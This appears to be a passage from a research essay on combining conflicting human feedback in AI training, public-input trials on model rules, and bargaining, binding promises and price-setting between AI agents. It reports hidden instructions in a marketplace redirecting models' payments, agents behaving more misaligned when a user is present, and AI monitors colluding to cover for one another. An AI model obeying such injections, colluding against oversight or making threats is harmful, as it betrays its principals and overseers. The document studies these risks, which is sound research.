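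Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that people who supply comparisons have an incentive to misreport them. Suppose 36 of the 55 shareholders who want to overdraw falsely claim to prefer the limit to the licence. The licence's average drops from 72.5% to 54.5%, and overdrawing wins with 55%. If all 55 make this claim, the other 45 can respond by pretending to like the limit best. The limit then wins with 72.5%, even though all 100 people prefer the licence to it. This takes organisation and some knowledge of the method, so paid raters working through unconnected questions are unlikely to try it. Shareholders, political campaigns and companies would have more reason to.

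Real training follows the Borda count only roughly. The theorem assumes that the model can give each answer any score, but a real scoring model uses the same limited set of parameters for every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model, unlike ordinary voting rules, can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. This happens because a slightly better fit on many other comparisons outweighs the one on which everyone agrees.

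Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose 20 of every 100 students gain 10 units of benefit from the information and the other 80 each lose 1 unit from the distraction. Mentioning the grants does 120 units more good than harm but loses four out of five comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no method can always rank responses by average benefit using only such comparisons. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

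### What better methods can offer

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory when people's feedback conflicts. The group included the computer scientist Stuart Russell as well as philosophers and voting theorists. Part of the case for the proposal is that developers already use some voting rule, so they might as well know which one and choose it deliberately.

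The clearest practical gain so far is in finding hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but did not label which standard applied to each pair. They tested scoring models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness judgments and 25% for the model trained on both.

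They then trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. The ranges revealed the mixture without anyone labeling it. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, against 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. In another version, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the harmful preferences to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%. The conflict here was between two standards, not two groups of people. The method should detect either kind of conflict, but judging answers by the low end of the range is itself a cautious policy.

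Other methods deal with particular defects. A developer can give less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that rewordings don't count as extra votes. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer must still decide what counts as close. Asking each person for two comparisons can, under some conditions, reveal enough about how strongly people feel to pursue other ideals, such as a result tolerable for everyone. Response times may provide some of the same information.

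Cycles need a different remedy. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability such that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat the lottery in an average vote. In the cycle among the three owners, each policy gets a one-third chance. With the 100 shareholders, overdrawing gets all the probability because it beats every alternative. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method based on this idea. If people's choices follow the usual formula with little noise, its worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the benefit achieved is at most about half that of ordinary training.

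A lottery suits a chatbot, which can give different answers in different conversations, better than it suits the decision about the river. The owner who wants the river to last may accept being outvoted, but it is harder to see why she should accept a ten-year licence chosen at random.

### Trials with the public

Several developers have asked the public directly what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-known early trial in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a language model to follow it. The team compared this model with one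 trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

The model trained on the public's principles did about as well at language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and showed less bias across nine social categories. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this points towards a more democratic kind of alignment, though the process was still a form of majority rule. As of *C3AI* (2025), nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution, so the reduction in bias can't be traced to specific wishes the public expressed.

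After the trial, Anthropic kept its own constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research encouraging respect for disability rights.

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a trial of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. One language model drafted statements that the group might endorse, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Participants tended to prefer these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample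 of the British population. In all, 5,734 people took part in the study.

The two theorems take people's rankings and the list of options as given, but mediation can change both. The owners of factory A might discover an option none of them had thought of, such as a five-year licence with a clause that protects the river. However, an owner who would give up a third of her income has more reason to hold out than the participants in the trial, who lost nothing by endorsing a statement they half agreed with.

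### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI has gone furthest since 2025 in using public input. Around 1,000 people took part in pilot studies for the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that early insights led to some changes.

A larger exercise followed that August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model use the Spec to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, most often on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content,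 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process had missed, but no researcher could read the comments of a million people.

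OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some of them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants had also given substantial support to political content tailored to particular people, and to erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because it risked large-scale individual targeting, and put off allowing erotica until it had done more research and product work.

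OpenAI had a decent reason for overruling its study participants on political content. The participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored political message looks harmless. The danger comes from someone sending a million of them, and a study of single answers cannot show what people think about that. But overruling the participants also meant that the public only advised OpenAI, which made the final decision.

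This work changed the Spec and probably had some effect on OpenAI's products, since the company uses the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. However, OpenAI announced the August changes before they had entered the Spec, and gave no comparison of a model's answers before and after. In a copy of the Spec's text, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

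Most recently, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that participants in the August study wrote or rated for judging answers. The full collection has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the group's combined ranking. The gap between these figures is some evidence of how much individuals differ from their group. Hitzig and colleagues also used the scores to compare several GPT-5 models. They present the scores as a diagnostic tool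 and caution that a higher score is not always better.

One of their prompts asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full collection, participants gave positive average ratings to two conflicting criteria, leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and including relevant Islamic context. The shorter version does not mention religion, so a developer who read only that version would not know about the conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their group, and they also published the full version, so readers can see what was left out.

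### Choices that come before the count

Every rule discussed so far needs a list of voters and a list of options, and someone has to choose both before applying it. OpenAI required participants to be able to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. The company also chose the prompts and generated the answers. Anthropic's trial included only Americans, and the researchers grouped and rewrote the public's proposals by hand before training the model. These choices are reasonable for an early study, but they influence the result as much as the manager does when she chooses which two policies the owners vote on.

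Technical work can measure that influence. A researcher can add more low-income students to the chatbot's panel and report how the answer about Pell Grants changes, or remove the limit from the shareholders' list and show that the licence now loses. But she cannot use such a test to decide how many low-income students belong on the panel, because the test itself needs a standard to measure against. Because of this gap, LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* treats whose interests count as a question for governance. In the river example, the town has no vote in factory A, and no method of counting the owners' votes will give it one.

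A method also cannot give the losers a reason to accept the result. Suppose the Borda count selects the licence, and the 55 shareholders who wanted to overdraw find out that they would have won a simple majority vote. A proof that the Borda count has attractive properties might persuade some of them, but others will ask who chose it. There would be a good answer if the company's articles had specified the rule before anyone knew how the shareholders would vote, but not if the developer had picked it afterwards.

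OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limits of its study, because people find a process with many automated parts harder to interpret. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants. In a later post on training models towards beneficial traits, researchers at OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately embody requires societal deliberation and collective input.

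### Institutions face the same theorems

Political institutions face the same mathematical limits. Arrow was writing about societies, and his theorem applies to a shareholders' meeting or a parliament as much as to a training method. If the three owners refer their disagreement to a board of three people who think as they do, the board will have the same cycle, and its chair will have the manager's power over the order of votes. Legislators also vote strategically. Anyone who objects to combining preferences by algorithm because every method is flawed has to object to elections as well.

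Institutions have ways to limit how much anyone loses from these flaws without repairing the voting rule itself. A party that loses an election can win the next one, a shareholder who keeps losing votes can sell her shares, and courts protect some rights from any majority. These arrangements also make particular people answerable for the choice of rule. A participant in a developer's survey cannot appeal the result or vote the developer out, though she can stop using the product.

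Institutions have often inherited their voting rules without examining them, and few committee members could say which of Arrow's conditions their procedures violate. A regulator that wanted public input on AI models would need the same technical analysis as a developer. It would have to know, for example, whether near-identical proposals can split or inflate support, and how many dishonest participants it would take to change the result. If an organised group of 36 people out of 100 could change the result, the regulator should find that out before promising to be bound by the vote.

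### Evidence that would help

It would be useful to know how often the choice of rule changes the answer in practice. If the Borda count, majority labels and lotteries nearly always agree on real questions, technical work on choosing between them has little to offer, and the debate should move to who takes part. OpenAI has published its participants' rankings, so researchers could start comparing the rules now. But each prompt had only about 17 participants, which gives a vote share a standard error of around 12 percentage points, too much to tell a 55–45 split from its reverse. With 1,000 people per prompt, it would fall below 2 points.

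Researchers could then keep the rule the same and change the panel, asking the same questions of people from different countries or income groups. If this changes the trained model far more than changing the rule does, the important decisions are about whom to ask, and a rule cannot make those.

A separate experiment is needed to test whether the losers accept the result. People could vote on how a chatbot should behave, and the researchers could tell those who lost that the rule had come from the company, an elected body or a randomly chosen panel of citizens, while keeping the rule and the result the same. LaCroix's case for governance would be much stronger if acceptance depended mostly on who had chosen the rule. If it depended mostly on whether people understood the rule and could check the count, better methods could contribute more than he allows. In the most realistic version, a developer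 would promise in advance to train a product on the outcome, within published limits, and would ask the losing side again whether they accepted the result after they had used the product for six months.

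## Bargaining and binding promises between AI agents

Suppose the owners of factory A settle their quarrel and tell their agent to seek a deal in which both factories limit their water use, and factory B's owners want the same deal. The two agents still have no reason to trust each other.

### Why talk is not enough

A's agent can send B's agent a message promising to limit. The message doesn't change the earnings table, so A still does better by overdrawing. B's agent can work this out, so it has no reason to change its plans. Even if A's agent is honest, B's agent can't tell, because a dishonest agent would send the same message. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other still all defected at the same time.

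A promise is a commitment only if the agent can't break it or would be worse off for breaking it. The contract that makes a factory pay compensation for overdrawing works the second way. Software might make breaking a promise impossible, because an agent can hand its decision to a program and let the other side read the program first. A human negotiator can't show anyone in advance how she will decide.

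### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this possibility in 2004. In his version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can do better by switching programs while the other's stays the same.

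The standard example is a program that limits if the other program is identical to it and otherwise overdraws. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper: according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee described it in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If factory A submits this program, B faces these possibilities:

| Factory B submits | A's program | B's program | A earns | B earns |
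|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The same program** | Limits | Limits | 3 | 3 |
| **A different program that limits** | Overdraws | Limits | 4 | 0 |
| **A different program that overdraws** | Overdraws | Overdraws | 1 | 1 |

A program that chose at random would earn B something between 0 and 1. B therefore does best by submitting the copy, and by the same reasoning so does A. B can't get the 4, because it would have to change its program to overdraw, and A's program would respond to the change. A's owners also never earn 0. This is a concrete version of Kosoy's suggestion that an uncooperative agent has reason to make itself cooperate with others that have done the same.

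Other pairs of programs are equilibria too. If both factories submit programs that always overdraw, neither gains by changing alone. In another equilibrium, A overdraws half the time while B always limits, and each program switches to overdrawing if the other factory submits a different program. A then earns 3.5 on average and B earns 1.5. B's owners may object to this split, but any other program would earn them at most 1.

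### From exact copies to proofs

The program that looks for an exact copy is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two engineering teams wrote the same rule in different programming languages, their agents would overdraw against each other forever.

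Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a more robust approach. A program could carry a list of programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it and keep it up to date. It could instead simulate the other program to predict what it will do, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

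They propose a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will limit. It limits if it finds one and otherwise overdraws. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, but a theorem in logic resolves this apparent circularity. Let A stand for "A's program limits", B for "B's program limits", and □S for "there is a proof of S".

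1. From the code, □A → B. If there is a proof that A limits, B's program finds it and limits.
2. For the same reason, □B → A.
3. A proof that both limit contains a proof about each, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Löb's theorem holds that whenever a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Taking S to be "A and B", the system can prove that both programs limit.

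Each program finds its proof, so both limit and earn 3. Mutual overdrawing would also have been consistent, but it doesn't occur because the programs look for proofs of cooperation and overdraw only when they find none. FairBot never earns 0 as long as its proof system proves only true statements, and it cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages.

FairBot limits against a program that always limits, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by overdrawing. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It limits only if it can prove that the other program will limit in return and that the other program would overdraw against one that always overdraws. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but overdraws against programs that always limit. An agent faithful to its principal might well choose PrudentBot, though the town downstream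 would prefer FairBot.

A search through all possible proofs might never end, but later work by Critch and others showed that programs can still cooperate when they search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided that length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since rebuilt the theory in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Nobody can yet prove theorems of this kind about a large language model, but a model can write a short program and let it make the decision.

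### Can language models use each other's programs?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict, from the code alone, whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, got 88% right when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all the words in the code with meaningless strings.

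An accuracy of 88% could be enough in the river example. Suppose B's program is either a genuine reciprocator or a fake that always overdraws, and A's agent limits its own draw only if it judges the program genuine. When it limits, it earns 3 if the program is genuine and 0 if it is fake. Refusing to trust any program always earns 1. If the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, relying on its judgement earns more on average than never trusting, as long as at least about one program in 16 is genuine. The real threshold would probably be higher, because a program written to mislead a reader would probably fool the model more often than the tested programs did.

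The researchers then had agents built on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their earnings, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches in a row, and each agent could read the other's previous program before rewriting its own. The researchers repeated this ten times.

The deceptive and purely self-interested agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match. After that they mostly responded to the opponent's past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they got simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move). Cooperation here therefore probably came more from repeated play than from reading code.

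Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. The purely self-interested agents took over in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. All the agents used one model, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would have exploited a weaker one. Unlike FairBot, the programs did not prove anything about each other.

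### Making a conflict less costly without settling it

Some conflicts are harder to resolve than the overdrawn river because each side wants a different deal and may fight for it. Game theorists' usual example is Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do badly if neither gives way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares letting two people play Chicken with giving them $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would have played, which nobody knows.

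In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed looking for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off whatever they would have done in the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries that claim the same seaway after the ice has melted. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. Before doing either, the countries agree to write "navy" or "announce" on slips of paper and turn them over together, and they promise to carry out a particular plan for each result.

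| What the countries choose | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| **One sends its navy** | 5 for that country, 0 for the other | 5 for that country, 2 for the other |
| **Both send their navies** | −10 each | −4 each |

The extra value comes from plans that neither country would follow without a binding promise. If one country takes the whole seaway and the other lets it, they get 8 and −1, a total of 7, compared with at most 5 in the original conflict. When only one country's slip says "navy", they draw lots, and the country with that slip has a two-thirds chance of taking the whole seaway and a one-third chance of giving way. On average, it gets 5 and the other country gets 2.

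Each payoff in the right-hand column is 0.6 times the one in the middle column plus 2, so the choice on paper has the same structure as the real one. If the countries would have chosen war, they still choose "navy" on paper, but each loses 4 instead of 10. The published figure for this case is −5.5, but only −4 fits the formula, and the countries can achieve it by tossing a coin between war and a shared seaway. Reducing the losses from war without changing the other payoffs would not be safe, because each country would then be more willing to send its navy.

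The method assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, which seems reasonable for programs but is less certain for governments facing an angry public. It also needs enforcement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose promises that observers can check afterwards from the parties' behavior, so that a court or a loss of reputation can punish a breach. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, the principals change the goals of the agents that play for them, so each side would need to see inside the other's agent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the idea into programs that read each other. If their usual choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs "renegotiate" and switch to one that is better for both.

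These schemes don't settle the original dispute. A country that would have backed down still does, and gets 2 while its rival gets 5. Finding a suitable scheme can also take a lot of computing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether players could gain safely just by giving up some of their options, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they found an efficient method for agreements like the one about the seaway.

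### Contracts between learning agents

A contract between the factories works if both sign it, but an agent that learns by trial and error might never propose one. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied this problem in *Get It in Writing*. In their set-up, one agent proposes a contract under which some actions trigger payments between the agents, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the payments change their rewards.

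They proved that if the agents can see everything that happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve. An outcome is stable if no agent would want to change its behaviour at any point in the game. They then tested this in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, the agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. The contracts there pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents share the cost. In another game, an ambulance can pay the cars in front to let it through.

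In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward. Without contracts they got stuck at mutual defection, even when they could give each other rewards. In the apple game with four or eight agents, ordinary training with contracts did less well, probably because agents judged contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore had agents first practise under random contracts and then choose among contracts. In the three complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller in charge of all the agents, except in a harvesting game with two agents and plenty of apples, where the agents hardly needed to cooperate.

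The theory also predicts a very unequal division, because the proposer keeps the whole gain. In a take-it-or-leave-it offer on the river, A's agent can propose that both factories limit and that B pays A 2 on signing. A then earns 5 and B earns 1, the same as B would have earned without a deal. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this inequality. They found that letting several agents make proposals can bring back wasteful outcomes, and that capping the payments to make the result fairer may reduce the total.

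### What private information costs

In all these examples, each side knows what the other stands to gain, but real bargainers often don't. Suppose the authority has given factory A a right to one unit of water, which B might buy. The water is worth *c* to A and *v* to B. Each factory knows only its own value, and both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The sale is worthwhile whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

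In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who had also worked on the voting theorem, proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The sale happens whenever it is worthwhile.
- Both sides, knowing their own figures, are willing to take part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

Each side has a reason to misstate its figure, B to get a lower price and A to get a higher one. A procedure can remove this incentive by charging B *c* and paying A *v*, so that neither side's report affects its own price. But A then receives *v* − *c* more than B pays in every sale. Averaged over all possible pairs of figures, with no sale counting as zero, the shortfall is 1/6. That equals the whole expected gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no other efficient procedure would need a smaller subsidy.

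Without a subsidy, the best procedure completes a sale only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The factories then trade 28% of the time, although trade would be worthwhile half the time. They miss only the trades with smaller gains, so they still get 9/64 of a unit on average, about 84% of the possible 1/6. Simple sealed offers can achieve this. Each side writes down a price, and if B's is at least as high as A's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that achieves the 84%, B offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and A asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the water is worth 0.6 to B and 0.5 to A, B offers 0.48 and A asks for 0.58, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.55.

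More capable agents would not remove this loss, because it comes from the incentive to conceal, not from mistakes. Letting programs read each other's code would help only if the code contained the true figures, and an owner who gains by hiding her figure would leave it out. The same theorem applies to ordinary contracts and courts, but an authority can change the theorem's conditions. It can compel a sale, demand audited accounts, or pay the subsidy. The subsidy would have to be about 0.167 per negotiation, and it would add 0.026 to the expected gains from trade.

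Signing earlier can also help. The theorem covers parties that already know their own figures when they decide whether to take part. If the factories signed before either knew how dry the year would be, they could in theory make every worthwhile sale without a subsidy. But a factory that later found the terms unfavourable would want to leave, so the agreement would have to be binding.

### Agents that haggle for people

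Theory also gives researchers a benchmark for agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language-model agents bargaining on behalf of firms with the theoretical equilibrium. The comparison can distinguish agents that create value from those that only take it from the other side and those that destroy it by stalling or accepting a bad deal.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with real goods, gives the clearest evidence on whether a stronger model gets its principal a better deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent, and the agents negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and one of these determined the real exchanges. In the other two, each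 participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did on average, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

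Participants did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and little was at stake. Strangers with more to lose might examine their deals more closely, though their agents might also bargain more aggressively.

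*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Models negotiated prices as buyers and sellers, and larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models got better deals in both roles. The choice of seller model affected the result more than the choice of buyer model. Some weaker models closed more deals than average but earned less from them, so a high rate of agreement can be a sign of poor bargaining.

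In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers built a larger simulated market in which up to 100 customer agents looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 business agents, and could search, ask questions and pay. When the search tool gave each customer agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse with ordinary search, and returning 100 results instead of three reduced the total benefit further, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

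Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. Answering quickly therefore helped a business 10 to 30 times more than having a better offer. The researchers also let businesses plant fake awards and hidden instructions in their descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored these, but hidden instructions could redirect every payment from GPT-4o and some smaller models. Bansal and colleagues compared markets run on different models and did not set strong agents against weak ones. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may wait for a second offer. A marketplace could also remove the advantage of speed for any model by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together.

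In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), language models negotiated with and without a simulated user who could guide them. The user's presence raised the agent's payout, but also the rate of behaviour that the researchers classed as misaligned. Both results held for all three models tested in the user's role. A principal who monitored only the payout would miss the increase in misaligned behaviour.

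### What the protocols leave to institutions

Each of these methods assumes that someone else has already solved another problem. Program equilibrium assumes that each agent runs the program it shows. If B shows A's agent a copy of its program but connects the pump to one that always overdraws, B earns 4 and A earns nothing. Special hardware can report which code a computer is running, but someone has to make and inspect the hardware, and check that factory B has no second intake pipe. Such checks are harder between rival companies or states.

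Contracts depend on the parties paying. In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, agents cannot break a contract because the payments are part of their rewards. But factory owners can refuse to pay, hide the money or go bankrupt. Each factory could leave a deposit with a third party, which would deter overdrawing in the same way as the authority's fine, but the factories would still need someone to rule on disputed meter readings and a remedy if the third party disappeared with the money.

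Several efficient deals are usually possible, and they favour different people. The two factories could earn 3 each, or A could earn 5 and B 1. Technical researchers can suggest a rule for choosing between such deals. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of what each gains over having no deal, which gives the factories 3 each. But if A has a well and could earn 2 without a deal, while B would still earn 1, Nash's rule gives A 3.5 and B 2.5, assuming payments are allowed. The split therefore depends on what each side has if talks fail, which often depends on the law, for instance on whether A has a right to use the well.

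No protocol protects the town, because the town takes no part in the negotiation. In the theory of contracts, "socially optimal" means the highest total utility for the agents alone. It would be easy to program an agent with a veto to represent the town, but deciding that the town deserves a veto and making the factories respect it are political tasks.

Project Deal raises another problem that needs both technical research and governance. If people can't tell that they have a weaker agent, they won't complain or switch. Researchers can measure how much worse an agent bargains, but someone with authority would have to require sellers of agent services to publish the result.

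### Threats and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues already worried that an agent able to bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat, and the programs in the river example could make such threats. Suppose A's agent moves first and publishes a program that overdraws 60% of the time if B's program always limits, and all the time otherwise. B earns 1.2 by giving in and 1 by refusing, so B's agent, if faithful, gives in, and A earns 3.6. If both agents publish such demands at once, neither demand is met and each earns 1.

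FairBot is a partial defence. It can't prove that A's program will limit, so it overdraws, and A earns only 1 from the threat, compared with 3 if A had submitted FairBot too. An owner can therefore remove the reason to threaten her by publishing a program that refuses unequal deals before the threat arrives. This turns bargaining into a race to commit first, which stronger or better-connected agents would probably win.

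Collusion is the more serious difficulty, because reliable promises help any agents that make them, including those that collude. Duclaux and colleagues study AI systems assigned to check one another, where cooperating means covering up. In their simulations, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. They conclude that safety schemes should control how much such systems can find out. For a marketplace designer, the same finding would be a reason to let trading agents see more.

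The objection is stronger against some tools than others. A contract that any party can veto is hard to use to threaten the other signatories, although a stronger agent can still use it to take most of the gain. Safe Pareto improvements also need joint agreement, and they reduce the damage from threats that an agent would have made anyway. A program that one side publishes alone is more dangerous. All three tools can harm outsiders, who have no veto. But an auditor can also read a program written for the other side to read, which is an advantage over a private understanding between two agents.

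### A test against the theoretical best

A good test would have agents from different developers bargain for people who know privately what a deal is worth to them. Researchers would draw those values from a known range, so that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem gives the highest gains any procedure could reach without a subsidy. Some pairs of agents could only exchange messages, some could also read each other's programs, and some could also sign a contract that the researchers enforce. If agents with an enforceable contract get close to that limit, reading programs adds little wherever courts work, and Christiano's faith in ordinary institutions would be justified for this kind of bargaining. If reading programs works nearly as well as contracts, it would be most valuable where no court has power over both sides.

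Some participants should be allowed to show one program and run another, and some to make threats, because a protocol that works only among honest users would fail in a market. The researchers should also give some people weaker agents and tell half of those people that their agents are weaker, to see whether the warning narrows the gap that Anthropic found. Some of the available deals should harm a person who has no agent. If that harm grows as the agents' promises become more reliable, an authority that can block such deals needs to exist before these tools spread.

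## Whether existing law can handle AI agents that set prices and make deals

Authorities can already block some deals that harm people who took no part in them. The standard example is price-fixing, in which sellers agree to keep prices high and their customers pay more. Researchers have studied pricing software for longer than most other kinds of AI agent, and courts and legislatures have begun to deal with it. Pricing software is therefore a good test of Christiano's view that ordinary institutions can handle conflicts among many AI systems.

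### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits companies from acting together to reduce competition, as ProMarket explains. Companies that watch each other's prices and separately decide to keep their own high do not break this law, even if customers pay as much as a cartel would charge. A practical reason for this distinction is that a court can order companies to stop making agreements but can hardly order them to ignore their rivals' prices.

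When sellers agree to fix prices, it makes little legal difference that software carries out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters through Amazon Marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed on prices, and he had written code to set his own prices accordingly. Prosecutors needed no new technique because they had evidence of the agreement.

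Suppose that the two factories on the river also sell the same product, which costs each of them 2 a unit to make. Every day 100 customers each buy one unit, and each factory's sales agent can charge 4, 5 or 6. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly. A factory that is cheaper by 1 gets 80 of them, and one that is cheaper by 2 gets all 100. Factory A's daily profit is then:

| | B charges 4 | B charges 5 | B charges 6 |
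|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges 4** | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| **A charges 5** | 60 | 150 | 240 |
| **A charges 6** | 0 | 80 | 200 |

If both charge 4, neither gains by changing its price alone, so 4 is the competitive price. If both charge 6, each earns twice as much, but either could earn 240 by dropping to 5. It would be illegal for the owners to sign an agreement to stay at 6, but each agent could charge 6 until the other undercuts it, and 4 from then on. Undercutting would then earn an agent 40 more today but 100 less on every later day, so it isn't profitable if the chance of another day is always at least two in seven. Customers would pay 50% more than the competitive price without anyone having made an agreement.

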